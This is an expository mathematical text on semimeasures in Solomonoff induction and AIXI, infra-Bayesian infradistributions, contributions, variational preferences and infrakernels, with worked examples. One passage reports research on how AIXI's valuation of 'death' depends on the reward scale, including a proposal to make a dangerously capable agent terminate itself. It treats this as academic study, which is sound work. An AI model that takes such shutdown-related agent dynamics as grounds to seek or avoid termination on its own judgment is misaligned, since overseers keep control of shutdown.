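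Approximating M(x) from below is simple, if slow. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), describes running all programs in parallel and adding each one's contribution when it finishes printing x. The running total rises towards M(x) and never overshoots. Solomonoff's normalisation gives this up. It sets the value of the empty string to 1 and then rescales the predictions at every step:

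M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa) / Σ M(xb), with the sum running over the symbols b.

The denominator also rises as more programs produce output, so the estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Hutter notes in *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* that the normalised predictor still dominates every hypothesis in the class, and that a computer can approximate it, though no longer from below.

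There is also more than one way to renormalise. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes an alternative to Solomonoff's rule that removes every program that eventually stops printing, then multiplies the remaining mass by a constant. Suppose that in the coin example, programs that print 0 first never stop, but half of the mass on sequences starting with 1 comes from programs that stop later. Solomonoff's rule gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. The alternative first reduces the masses to 0.4 and 0.2, which then become 2/3 and 1/3. The bet that pays 10 on heads and 6 on tails is worth 8 under Solomonoff's rule and about 7.33 under the alternative.

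Normalising improves prediction in at least one case. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011), Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane consider sequences in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The normalised predictor learns to predict the even bits, but on some of these sequences M never becomes confident about them. This is evidence for treating the missing probability as a defect, at least when the goal is prediction. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) continues work on the problem.

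### Loss as death

The meaning of the loss matters more when an agent has to act. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward under a version of Solomonoff's mixture. At each step it takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the loss at a step as the probability that no percept arrives. Without a percept, AIXI's policy cannot select another action, so the interaction ends, which the paper calls death.

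"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. It compares this with a model that represents death explicitly, by assigning the missing probability to a special percept that has reward 0 and repeats forever once it appears. This turns the semimeasure into an ordinary probability measure, and the paper proves that every policy has the same value in the new environment as in the original. An agent that uses semimeasures therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even if nobody chose that number.

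This makes AIXI's behaviour depend on the zero of the reward scale. Suppose the agent knows its environment, and one of its actions leads to certain death. Martin and colleagues prove that it avoids this action if rewards are non-negative and some alternative has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes the fatal action, because death's value of 0 is then the best available. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that uses proper probabilities and the usual discounted rewards, but here it can turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this to make an agent terminate itself if it becomes dangerously capable, but they warn that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

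An agent that doesn't know its environment also lowers its estimate of the risk of death as it survives. Suppose that one hypothesis gives each step a 0.2 probability of death, and that its normalised version makes the same predictions given survival but has no risk. Every percept is 0.8 times as probable on the risky hypothesis as on the safe one. After ten steps, the weight of the risky hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of its initial value. Only death could favour the risky hypothesis, and the agent can't learn from its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that, if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk on the path it actually follows tends to zero with probability 1, whatever the real risk is. In the long run, then, the agent's predictions along that path approach those of the normalised environment.

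This holds only for the path the agent takes. If the only danger is a cliff and the agent never jumps, its experience fits the risky and safe hypotheses equally well, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### Loss as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops printing may just be a model that has run out of predictions. They propose that the missing probability could represent ignorance about how the sequence continues.

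They begin with a theorem that gives the loss a precise location. If ν(ε) = 1, there is exactly one probability measure P on finite and infinite sequences together for which ν(x) is the probability of starting with x. Under P, the probability that the sequence is x and then ends is L(x). Leike and Hutter had already treated semimeasures as measures of this kind in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015). Wyeth and Hutter use P to extend ν from strings to events, which are now sets of infinite sequences:

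ν(S) = P(S) + Σ P(x), where the sum runs over the strings x whose infinite continuations all lie in S.

The mass that stops at x counts towards an event only if the event occurs however x continues. Dempster's construction works the same way, with each finite string mapped to the set of its continuations. In the coin example, the 0.2 stops at the empty string, so it counts only towards the whole space.

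Informally, each probability measure in the core of ν takes the mass lost at x and divides it among the continuations of x in some way. To value a payoff f, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for non-negative f is

∫ ν(f ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

The Choquet integral adds up, over all levels b, the credence that the payoff will be at least b. The coin bet certainly pays at least 6, so the levels up to 6 contribute 6 × 1. Only heads pays more, so the levels from 6 to 10 contribute 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, and the total is 7.6. This matches the worst-case value from before because, for these semimeasures, the Choquet integral of a bounded payoff equals the payoff's smallest expectation over the core. Wyeth and Hutter show that the integral also equals an ordinary expectation under P if one values each sequence that stops as if it had continued in the worst possible way.

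Their example is an environment with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction ends with probability 1/2 before the reward arrives. A reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If the agent always takes action 2, it receives the reward at step t with probability 2⁻ᵗ. If stopping pays nothing, this is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1.

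If the missing probability stands for ignorance, the worst continuation after a stop still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest reward in this environment. Wyeth and Hutter note that action 2 is then worth more than 2/3. Their formula gives 4/3, so the agent should now choose action 2. Normalising removes the risk and raises the value of action 2 to 2.

Lowering both rewards by 1 removes the disagreement. Action 1 now pays 0 and action 2 pays 1. The agent that treats the missing probability as death values them at 0 and 1/3, so it switches to action 2. The Choquet values are also 0 and 1/3, but each has fallen by exactly 1, so their ranking is unchanged. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two valuations always agree when rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation then pays 0 forever, as death does.

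The two also differ in what a computer can approximate. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value of a policy can be approximated from below if the utility function is continuous and both it and the semimeasure can be approximated from below. With negative rewards, the value that treats loss as death generally can't be approximated this way. A stopped sequence then has a utility of its own that may be better than its worst continuation, so its contribution depends directly on L(x). L(x) is the difference between two quantities that a computer can only approximate from below, so estimates of it can rise or fall. For the same reason, no Choquet integral of this kind can represent every utility function that the death interpretation allows.

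This is a modest advantage for treating loss as ignorance. Wyeth and Hutter say that their result does not directly improve the best existing results on approximating AIXI, because those need only a weaker kind of computability. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and that a well-founded method of normalising might be better. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs, and says that its implications for rationality need further study.

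## What is an infradistribution, and does it sum to less than one?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions, and the value of a payoff is its smallest expectation over that set. An infradistribution also takes the worst case over a set, but each member of the set can have a total mass of more or less than 1 and can include a guaranteed payoff.

### A-measures

Kosoy and Appel call the members of the set a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is an additive measure with non-negative weights and b is a number that is at least 0. If m has total mass λ, we can write it as λμ, a probability distribution μ multiplied by λ. The a-measure values a payoff function f at

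m(f) + b = λμ(f) + b,

where μ(f) is the expectation of f under μ. The number b is a payoff that arrives whatever the outcome. When λ + b = 1, Kosoy and Appel suggest a simple reading: with probability λ the agent plays the gamble under μ, and with probability b the gamble never starts and the agent receives 1. They offer no such reading for a mass above 1.

If H is a set of a-measures, its value for f is the value given by its worst member:

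h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

Here "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum when one exists. Kosoy and Appel picture an adversary named Murphy, who sees the payoff function and then picks the a-measure.

Suppose Gus cares only whether tomorrow is dry or wet, and his belief state has two a-measures. The first is an ordinary distribution that gives dry and wet 0.5 each, with b = 0. The second gives wet 0.6 and dry 0, with b = 0.4.

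| Payoff | Value under the first | Value under the second | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 if dry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 if wet | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 if dry | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 2 for certain | 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Gus and Dev both have credences of 0.4 in dry, 0.5 in wet and 1 in the whole space, but they value a prize of 0.5 on dry differently. Dev has a credal set in which the probability of a dry day runs from 0.4 to 0.5, so he values the prize at 0.2, half his value for the full ticket. Gus values it at 0.25, because his worst case for small prizes on dry is the first a-measure. For large prizes his worst case is the second, which ignores dry days and whose guaranteed 0.4 no longer makes up for this. His credences in events therefore don't determine his values for other payoffs.

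### Normalisation

An infradistribution must satisfy h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for payoffs that are the same in every outcome. Each a-measure values the constant 0 at b and the constant 1 at λ + b. The two conditions therefore require that:

1. some member of H has b = 0;
2. every member has λ + b ≥ 1, and some member has λ + b = 1.

Gus's first a-measure has b = 0, and both of them have λ + b = 1.

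Kosoy and Appel call an object an "inframeasure" if it meets all their conditions for an infradistribution except normalisation. Shifting and rescaling its values turns it into an infradistribution, provided that it gives the constants 0 and 1 different values. They first defined the theory for payoffs between 0 and 1, where normalisation means that the worst and best possible payoffs keep their values. They later extended it to all bounded payoffs, where they concede that fixing the value of 1 is more arbitrary. One could instead require, for example, that −1 be worth −1.

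The choice has odd consequences outside the original range. For example, Gus values a guaranteed 2 at only 1.6. In general, an infradistribution h values a constant c at no less than c if c is between 0 and 1, and at no more than c otherwise. This is because the graph of h(c) passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1) and never bends upwards, so it lies on or above the line h(c) = c between those points and on or below it elsewhere.

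### Which sets are equivalent

Different sets of a-measures can give every payoff the same value. Three ways of enlarging a set leave h unchanged.

The convex hull adds all mixtures of members, which never lower the minimum, for the same reason as in a credal set. Closure adds the limits of sequences of members. The value of f at a limit is the limit of its values along the sequence, so it can't fall below their greatest lower bound. Upper completion adds, for each (m, b), every pair (m, b′) with b′ > b. The value of f is higher at these pairs than at (m, b), so Murphy never has a reason to choose them.

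Kosoy and Appel enlarge every set in all three ways, which gives equivalent sets a single standard form. For Gus, this adds the mixtures of his two a-measures, then every a-measure made by raising the guaranteed payoff b of an original or a mixture. The a-measures that matter are the minimal points, whose b cannot be lowered without leaving the set. Gus's minimal points are his original two a-measures and their mixtures.

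The standard form also requires the measures to satisfy a compactness condition. If there are finitely many outcomes, this means that the total masses λ have an upper bound. So an infradistribution, in its set form, is a closed, convex and upper-complete set of a-measures that is normalised and meets the compactness condition.

### The same object as a functional

One can also define an infradistribution without mentioning a-measures, as a rule h that assigns a value to every bounded continuous payoff function. Kosoy and Appel require five properties:

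1. Monotonicity: if f pays at least as much as g in every outcome, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
2. Concavity: h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(g) for every p between 0 and 1.
3. Normalisation: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
4. Lipschitz continuity: some constant K exists such that changing the payoffs by at most d never changes the value by more than Kd.
5. Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set of outcomes such that, if f and g agree on it, their values differ by at most ε times the largest difference between f and g.

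Concavity means that a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values. This reflects caution, because a payoff that is good in dry weather can offset the risk of one that is good in wet weather. An even mixture of Gus's two tickets pays 0.5 whatever happens, so it is worth 0.5 to him, while the tickets are worth 0.45 on average.

The fifth property always holds when there are finitely many outcomes. On the positive whole numbers, where the compact sets are the finite ones, it rules out spreading credence evenly over all the numbers, as countable additivity does in Kolmogorov's theory. It also rules out total ignorance about which number is the true one. Under total ignorance, h(f) would be the greatest lower bound of f, so a constant payoff of 1 would be worth 1, but a payoff of 1 on any finite set and 0 elsewhere would be worth 0. The property allows total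 ignorance about a coin's bias, because the interval from 0 to 1 is compact.

Kosoy and Appel prove that the two definitions describe the same objects. The formula for h above turns each set into a functional with the five properties. To go back, one collects all the a-measures that never value a payoff below h:

H = { (m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f }.

For a given measure m, the lowest b that qualifies is the largest amount by which h(f) exceeds m(f), over all f. Kosoy and Appel write this using the convex conjugate, a standard tool of convex analysis, and name the result LF-duality after Legendre and Fenchel.

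The simplest case has only one possible outcome, so a payoff is a single number x. Each a-measure is then a straight line, λx + b, with slope λ and height b at x = 0. The lower edge of a collection of such lines is a curve that never falls and bends only downwards. Conversely, any such curve is the lower edge of all the lines that stay on or above it. With more outcomes, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts replace the lines. The core of a capacity is built similarly, but it compares distributions with the capacity only on events. The construction here makes the comparison on all payoffs, so it loses no information.

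Ordinary probability is the case in which h is linear. If there are finitely many outcomes, let p(ω) be the value of a ticket that pays 1 in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. These numbers are non-negative because h is monotone, and they add up to h(1) = 1 because h is linear. They are therefore probabilities, and linearity gives h(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), the usual expectation.

In set form, an ordinary distribution μ has one minimal point, (μ, 0). Conversely, if (m, b) is the only minimal point, normalisation requires b = 0 and mass λ = 1, so m must be a probability distribution. So a single a-measure with mass less than 1 can't be an infradistribution, whatever its guaranteed payoff b. For example, Carla's measure has λ = 0.9. With b = 0, it assigns 0.9 to the whole space. With b = 0.1, it assigns 1 to the whole space but also assigns 0.1 to a payoff of nothing.

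### Special classes

Kosoy and Appel single out several classes of infradistributions, each of which can be described by a property of h or by a condition on the minimal points.

| Class | Property of h | Condition on every minimal point |
|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | h(af) = a h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz | changing payoffs by at most d changes h by at most d | λ ≤ 1 |
| cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 |
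| C-additive | h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c | λ = 1 |
| crisp | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for every constant c and a ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and b = 0 |
| sharp | h(f) is the lowest value of f on a compact set C | λ = 1 and b = 0, and the minimal points are all the distributions on C |

Homogeneity means that multiplying a payoff by ten multiplies its value by ten, and likewise for any other scale factor. C-additivity means that adding a sure bonus to any gamble raises its value by the amount of the bonus. Gus's belief state has neither property. It is cohomogeneous, which means that value scales with payoff when both are measured from the best payoff, 1, instead of from 0. If Gus starts with a guaranteed payoff of 1 and then stands to lose an amount a if it is wet, the value of his position falls by 0.6a, for any a.

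A crisp infradistribution is equivalent to an ordinary credal set, because all its minimal points are probability distributions without guaranteed payoffs. Dev's belief state is crisp. A crisp infradistribution is also sharp if the only uncertainty is which outcome Murphy will choose from a set C. For example, someone who knows only that it will rain or snow has a sharp infradistribution, and values every gamble at the lower of its payoffs in rain and snow.

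Any two of the conditions b = 0, λ = 1 and λ + b = 1 in the last column imply the third, so an infradistribution with any two of the three matching properties is crisp. An infradistribution that is homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz is also crisp, because these properties require b = 0 and λ ≤ 1, and normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so λ = 1.

### Does the whole space get less than one?

The blog post *Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* describes infra-Bayesianism as weakening Kolmogorov's second axiom, so that p(S) ≤ 1 for the whole space S. The description is explicitly from memory, and the whole post is labelled a very early idea. If the description were right, an infradistribution would resemble Carla's credences.

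The credence that an infradistribution h gives to an event is the value of a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. On an infinite space, some of these tickets have discontinuous payoffs, so h may not assign them a value, but it always assigns one to the ticket on the whole space S. That ticket pays 1 in every outcome, so its value is h(1), which is 1 by definition. Kolmogorov's second axiom therefore still holds.

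The members of the set are a likely source of the confusion, since an a-measure can have a total mass of less than 1. But normalisation requires λ + b ≥ 1, so a member with mass λ must come with a guaranteed payoff of at least 1 − λ. Gus's second a-measure has a mass of 0.6, but its guaranteed 0.4 brings the value of the ticket on S back to 1. There must also be a member with b = 0, which must have a mass of at least 1, so the members of an infradistribution can't all have a mass below 1.

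Additivity is the axiom that fails, as it does for Dev. In many cases it fails in the expected direction, with credences in an event A and its opposite that sum to 1 or less. This always happens when H contains a probability distribution P with b = 0, because then

h(A) + h(not A) ≤ P(A) + P(not A) = 1,

where h(A) is short for the value of the ticket on A.

Infradistributions in every class in the table have such a member. If an infradistribution is 1-Lipschitz, cohomogeneous or C-additive, normalisation ensures that it has a minimal point with b = 0. The mass of this point is at most 1 by the condition for the class and at least 1 by normalisation, so the point is a probability distribution. A homogeneous infradistribution has a member with λ + b = 1. This member must be minimal, because lowering its b would bring λ + b below 1, so it has b = 0 and λ = 1. Crisp and sharp infradistributions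 already consist of probability distributions.

Outside these classes the sum can exceed 1. Let μ be the distribution of a fair coin and let

h(f) = min(2μ(f), 1).

This comes from two a-measures, 2μ with no guaranteed payoff and the zero measure with a guaranteed payoff of 1. Their values of λ + b are 2 and 1, and the first has b = 0, so h is normalised. It is also monotone and concave, and a payoff change of d never moves it by more than 2d, so it meets the definition. A ticket on heads has an expectation of 0.5, so h gives it a value of 1. A ticket on tails also gets 1, so the credences in heads and tails sum to 2, even though a ticket that pays on either gets only 1.

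This is an unnatural way to describe a fair coin, but on a finite space any capacity can supply the credences of an infradistribution. Given a capacity ν, we can build one by including, for each event B, an a-measure that puts a mass of 1 on every outcome outside B and has b = ν(B). Under this a-measure, a ticket on A is worth ν(B) plus the number of outcomes of A that lie outside B. Choosing B = A gives ν(A). No other choice gives less, because if B contains A, then ν(B) ≥ ν(A), and otherwise some outcome of A lies outside B and the value is at least 1. So an infradistribution can produce Eve's credences, although no credal set can.

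The general definition therefore places only three requirements on credences in events: the impossible event gets 0, the whole space gets 1, and no event gets less than any of its parts. The description "credences that sum to at most one" is accurate for the classes in the table but not for all infradistributions.

### Contributions

A later part of the theory does use measures with a mass of at most 1 and no guaranteed payoff. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider an agent that treats itself as part of the physical universe and reasons about which computations the universe runs. They define a contribution on a finite set X as a function θ that assigns the elements of X non-negative numbers that sum to at most 1. A contribution is a sub-normalised measure, the same kind of object that represents Carla's credences.

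The guaranteed payoff disappears because they switch from payoffs to losses. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, and let the loss be L = 1 − f. Take an a-measure (θ, b) with λ + b = 1. Its value for f is

θ(f) + b = λ − θ(L) + b = 1 − θ(L).

Minimising the value of f therefore means maximising the expected loss θ(L). The calculation no longer includes b, which equals the missing mass, 1 − λ. Gus's two a-measures become the contributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.6), where the first number is the mass on dry and the second is the mass on wet. A ticket on dry has a loss of 1 if the outcome is wet, so its expected losses are 0.5 and 0.6. The larger loss gives the ticket a value of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, as before.

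Kosoy and Appel call the change purely notational and say it doesn't affect the decision theory. A belief state is now a closed, convex set of contributions that is also downward closed, meaning that if it contains θ, it contains every contribution that is nowhere larger than θ. They call such a set a homogeneous ultracontribution. If it contains at least one full probability distribution, it is a homogeneous ultradistribution, the counterpart of a cohomogeneous infradistribution. Downward closure replaces upper completion. Losses are never negative, so removing mass can't raise the expected loss, and including the smaller contributions doesn't change the maximum expected loss.

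The terms have changed since then. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* keeps the word "contribution" but calls the sets supracontributions and describes them as fuzzy sets of distributions. A distribution P can belong partially to a supracontribution, whereas it is either in a credal set or not. Its degree of membership is the largest p, from 0 to 1, for which the scaled-down measure pP is in the supracontribution. In Gus's case, the even distribution belongs to degree 1, and the distribution that makes wet weather certain belongs to degree 0.6.

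A supracontribution need not contain a probability distribution, so the claim about p(S) can be true of one. Suppose Gus dropped the even distribution and kept only the contribution (0, 0.6) and everything below it. The largest mass that any member gives to the whole space is then 0.6. Converted back to payoffs, this belief state assigns a value of 1 to a certain payoff of 1, but a value of 0.4 to a certain payoff of 0, so it is not an infradistribution unless it is rescaled. The smallest supracontribution contains only the zero measure and assigns an expected loss of 0 to everything.

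*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* interprets the missing mass as the probability of a logical contradiction. It uses this to model problems in which someone can predict the agent perfectly, such as XOR blackmail. In that problem, an agent's house has termites with probability 0.01, and termites would cost $1 million. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict the agent. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or if there are termites and the agent won't pay. On a scale from 0 to 1, losing $1,000 is a loss of 0.001 and losing $1 million is a loss of 1.

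In the model, Murphy picks the prediction, and mass vanishes wherever the agent's action contradicts it. Suppose that the agent's policy is to pay.

- If the prediction is "will pay", the letter arrives with probability 0.99 and costs 0.001, and termites come without a letter with probability 0.01. The expected loss is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099.
- If the prediction is "won't pay", there are no termites and no letter with probability 0.99, which costs nothing. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the agent pays, contradicting the prediction. That mass vanishes, leaving a contribution with a total of 0.99 and an expected loss of 0.

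If the policy is to pay, the worst-case expected loss is 0.01099. If the policy is to refuse, a correct prediction leads to an expected loss of 0.01 from the termites. A false prediction also leads to a loss of 0.01. In that case, the letter arrives with probability 0.99 and the agent refuses, which contradicts the prediction, so that mass vanishes and only 0.01 remains. Refusing has the lower worst-case loss, and it is the better policy because paying never gets rid of any termites.

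Vanished mass counts as a loss of 0, the best possible result. This differs from both readings of semimeasures that Wyeth and Hutter compared, death and ignorance. The earlier coin bet, with 0.2 of the probability missing, was worth 6.4 or 7.6 on those readings. It would be worth 8.4 if the missing mass paid 10, taken as the best possible payoff. A contradiction should have this effect if its purpose is to rule out a case. Murphy maximises the loss, so he gains nothing from a branch whose mass disappears.

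### Lower previsions and variational preferences

Crisp infradistributions are the same objects as Walley's coherent lower previsions, apart from the technical conditions on infinite spaces. His third condition, L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g), follows from concavity and homogeneity. Concavity means that the average of f and g is worth at least the average of their values, and homogeneity lets us double both sides. Without homogeneity the doubling can fail, so min(2μ(f), 1) can value two tickets at 1 each but the pair at only 1. His first condition, that a gamble is worth at least its lowest payoff, can also fail without homogeneity. Gus, for example, values a guaranteed payoff of 2 at only 1.6. Every infradistribution does satisfy this condition for payoffs between 0 and 1.

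Economists had already generalised credal sets in one of the directions that infradistributions take. In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for preferences that rank options by their worst-case expected utility over a credal set. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini relaxed these axioms in 2006 and obtained what they called variational preferences. A person with such preferences values f at

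V(f) = min over P of [ E_P(u(f)) + c(P) ],

where u is a utility function and c(P) is a cost attached to each distribution P. As *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) sets out, the cost lies between 0 and infinity, is convex and lower semicontinuous (it can't jump upwards at a limit), and has a greatest lower bound of 0. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023) reads the cost as a measure of implausibility. The person fears the least favourable distribution, but gives less weight to that fear when the distribution is far-fetched.

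If we measure payoffs in utility, this is the formula for a C-additive infradistribution on a finite space. Every minimal point of such an infradistribution has λ = 1, so it pairs a probability distribution with a guaranteed payoff b, which corresponds to the cost. Because H is convex and closed, the cost is convex and lower semicontinuous, and because h(0) = 0, its greatest lower bound is 0, as variational preferences require. If the cost is 0 for distributions in a credal set and infinite for all others, the person ignores the others, and the formula reduces to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) describes this all-or-nothing treatment as the extreme structure that variational preferences avoid.

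The economists' reason for dropping certainty independence also explains why someone might want b > 0. Gilboa and Schmeidler assume this condition, which implies that a person who prefers one option to another still prefers it after mixing both with the same constant in the same proportion. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains the objection that she may prefer the first option only because it is less ambiguous, and that ambiguity hardly matters once both options consist almost entirely of the constant.

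For example, suppose a person assigns no penalty to the even distribution over dry and wet, and a penalty of 0.3 to the distribution that makes wet certain. She values a ticket on dry at 0.3, the smaller of 0.5 and 0 + 0.3, so she would rather have 0.4 for certain. If both payoffs are halved, which amounts to mixing each equally with 0, the ticket is worth 0.25, the smaller of 0.25 and 0.3, and the certain payment is worth 0.2, so she prefers the ticket. This switch can't happen with a credal set, because half a ticket is then always worth half as much as a whole one. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini keep a weaker axiom, under which her ranking can depend on the proportion of the constant in the mixture but not on which constant it is.

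An infradistribution can also let λ differ from 1, and a sure bonus may then change how cautious a person is. Gus values a payoff of 0.5 on dry and 0 on wet at 0.25. If he also receives 0.5 for certain, the first a-measure gives 0.75 and the second gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.7. He takes the lower figure, so his value rises by only 0.45, which means the bonus has made him more cautious. Many economists find it more natural for a bonus to make people less cautious. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (2024) studies people who become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off, and represents them with a family of cost functions that depends on the option they are valuing.

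Both literatures give reasons to prefer λ = 1. *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* shows that people who are averse to uncertainty and value plans over time recursively and monotonically must have variational preferences. Kosoy and Appel find C-additivity useful when they build beliefs about a sequence of events one step at a time, because it lets them take a payoff already received out of the valuation of what comes next. They still keep the general definition, because updating on an observation can turn an ordinary credal set into a set of a-measures with unequal masses and guaranteed payoffs.

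## How does an infrakernel generalise a Markov kernel?

To form beliefs about a sequence of events, a person needs a rule that leads from each stage to the next. In ordinary probability this rule is a Markov kernel, such as Ann's table of probabilities for tomorrow's weather given today's. Ann could weaken her table by letting its rows sum to less than 1, which gives up normalisation, as Carla does. She could also weaken it by replacing each row with a set of distributions, which gives up additivity, as Dev does.

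### Rows that lose mass

Suppose the weather follows Ann's table, and an automatic station reports it each day. The station breaks down overnight with probability 0.1 after a dry day and 0.2 after a wet one. The probabilities of tomorrow's reports are then as follows.

| | Reports dry | Reports wet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry today | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Wet today | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

Each row is a sub-normalised measure. Mathematicians call such a table a sub-Markov kernel or, as in Vákár and Ong's *On S-Finite Measures and Kernels* (2018), a subprobability kernel. Two steps combine by the same matrix multiplication as before. If today is dry, the station reports dry weather in two days with probability 0.72 × 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.576 and wet weather with probability 0.216. The total has fallen to 0.792 and keeps falling with every further step.

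Adding a third state, "broken", restores the missing mass. The dry row becomes 0.72, 0.18 and 0.1, the wet row becomes 0.32, 0.48 and 0.2, and a broken station stays broken with probability 1. A state that leads only to itself is called absorbing, and death was the absorbing state in the model of AIXI. Similarly, Vákár and Ong add one extra output, which stands for failure, to handle functions that are undefined for some inputs.

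Rescaling the rows instead can give the wrong answer. It turns the station's table back into Ann's, which gives a probability of 0.72 that the weather will be dry in two days. The probability given that the station is still working then is 0.576 / 0.792, or about 0.727. This is higher because wet days cause more breakdowns, so a station that is still working has probably seen more dry days. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński (2025) prove in *Partial Markov Categories* that rescaling the first stage early doesn't change the result if one rescales again at the end. The error here comes from rescaling the second stage before combining it with the first.

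### Rows known only up to a set

Now suppose the station is reliable but nobody knows the exact table. The probability that the next day is wet (state 1) is between 0.2 and 0.4 after a dry day (state 0), and between 0.5 and 0.7 after a wet day. Ann's table, with 0.2 and 0.6, is one of many that fit these ranges.

Each row is now a credal set, and the table defines an imprecise Markov chain, the term de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur use in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2008). *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) traces the idea of a set-valued chain to the Markov set-chains that Hartfiel and Seneta developed in 1994.

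One could compute such a chain by multiplying every admissible pair of tables, but de Cooman and colleagues show that lower and upper expectations are far more efficient. The calculation runs backwards from the payoff. Take a ticket that pays 1 if the chain is in state 1 after two steps. With one step left, its lowest expectation is 0.2 from state 0 and 0.5 from state 1. With two steps left, one treats these two numbers as the payoffs and minimises again:

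- from state 0: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.26
- from state 1: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

These are the lower probabilities of being in state 1 after two steps. The same calculation with the upper limits gives upper probabilities of 0.52 and 0.61. Ann's table gives 0.28 and 0.44, which lie inside the two intervals.

With finitely many states, one can compute each minimum efficiently by linear programming, as *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (2025) notes.

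In this calculation, the worst probabilities can change from one step to the next, even when both steps use the same row. Suppose today is dry and a ticket pays 1 if tomorrow is dry and the day after is wet. In the worst case, the probability of rain is 0.4 tomorrow and, if tomorrow is dry, 0.2 the day after, so the ticket is worth (1 − 0.4) × 0.2 = 0.12. If a single unknown table applied every day, with probability p of rain after a dry day, the ticket would be worth (1 − p)p, which is at least 0.16 for p between 0.2 and 0.4. An imprecise Markov chain therefore covers both ignorance of a fixed table and weather whose probabilities change from day to day within known limits.

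### The definition of an infrakernel

An infrakernel K assigns to each input x an infradistribution K(x) over outputs. K(x)(f) is the value of a payoff f to someone who already knows x. Each row K(x) can be an ordinary distribution, as in a Markov kernel, or a credal set or any other infradistribution. A sub-Markov row with no guaranteed payoff doesn't qualify, because its probabilities sum to less than one and so it isn't normalised.

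If there are finitely many inputs, any such table is an infrakernel. For infinitely many inputs, Kosoy and Appel add three conditions:

1. Boundedness: one Lipschitz constant works for every K(x). There is a single limit on how strongly the values can react to a change in the payoffs.
2. Pointwise convergence: if a sequence of inputs converges to x, the values that they give to any payoff f converge to K(x)(f).
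3. Shared compact almost-support: for every compact set of inputs and every ε > 0, a single compact set of outputs accounts for all but ε of the behaviour of every K(x) in the group.

The conditions make it possible to chain stages. Working backwards turns K(x)(f) into a payoff that depends on x, and an infradistribution is defined only for bounded, continuous payoffs. Suppose K(n)(f) = min(nμ(f), 1) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, which extends the earlier example min(2μ(f), 1). Then a certain loss of 1 has value −n, so its values have no lower bound as n grows, and the first condition fails. The second condition rules out jumps. If a road is certainly icy below 0°C and certainly clear at 0°C or above, the value of a ticket on ice jumps from 1 to 0 at 0°C. The third condition limits ignorance about where the outputs lie, as compact almost-support does for a single infradistribution.

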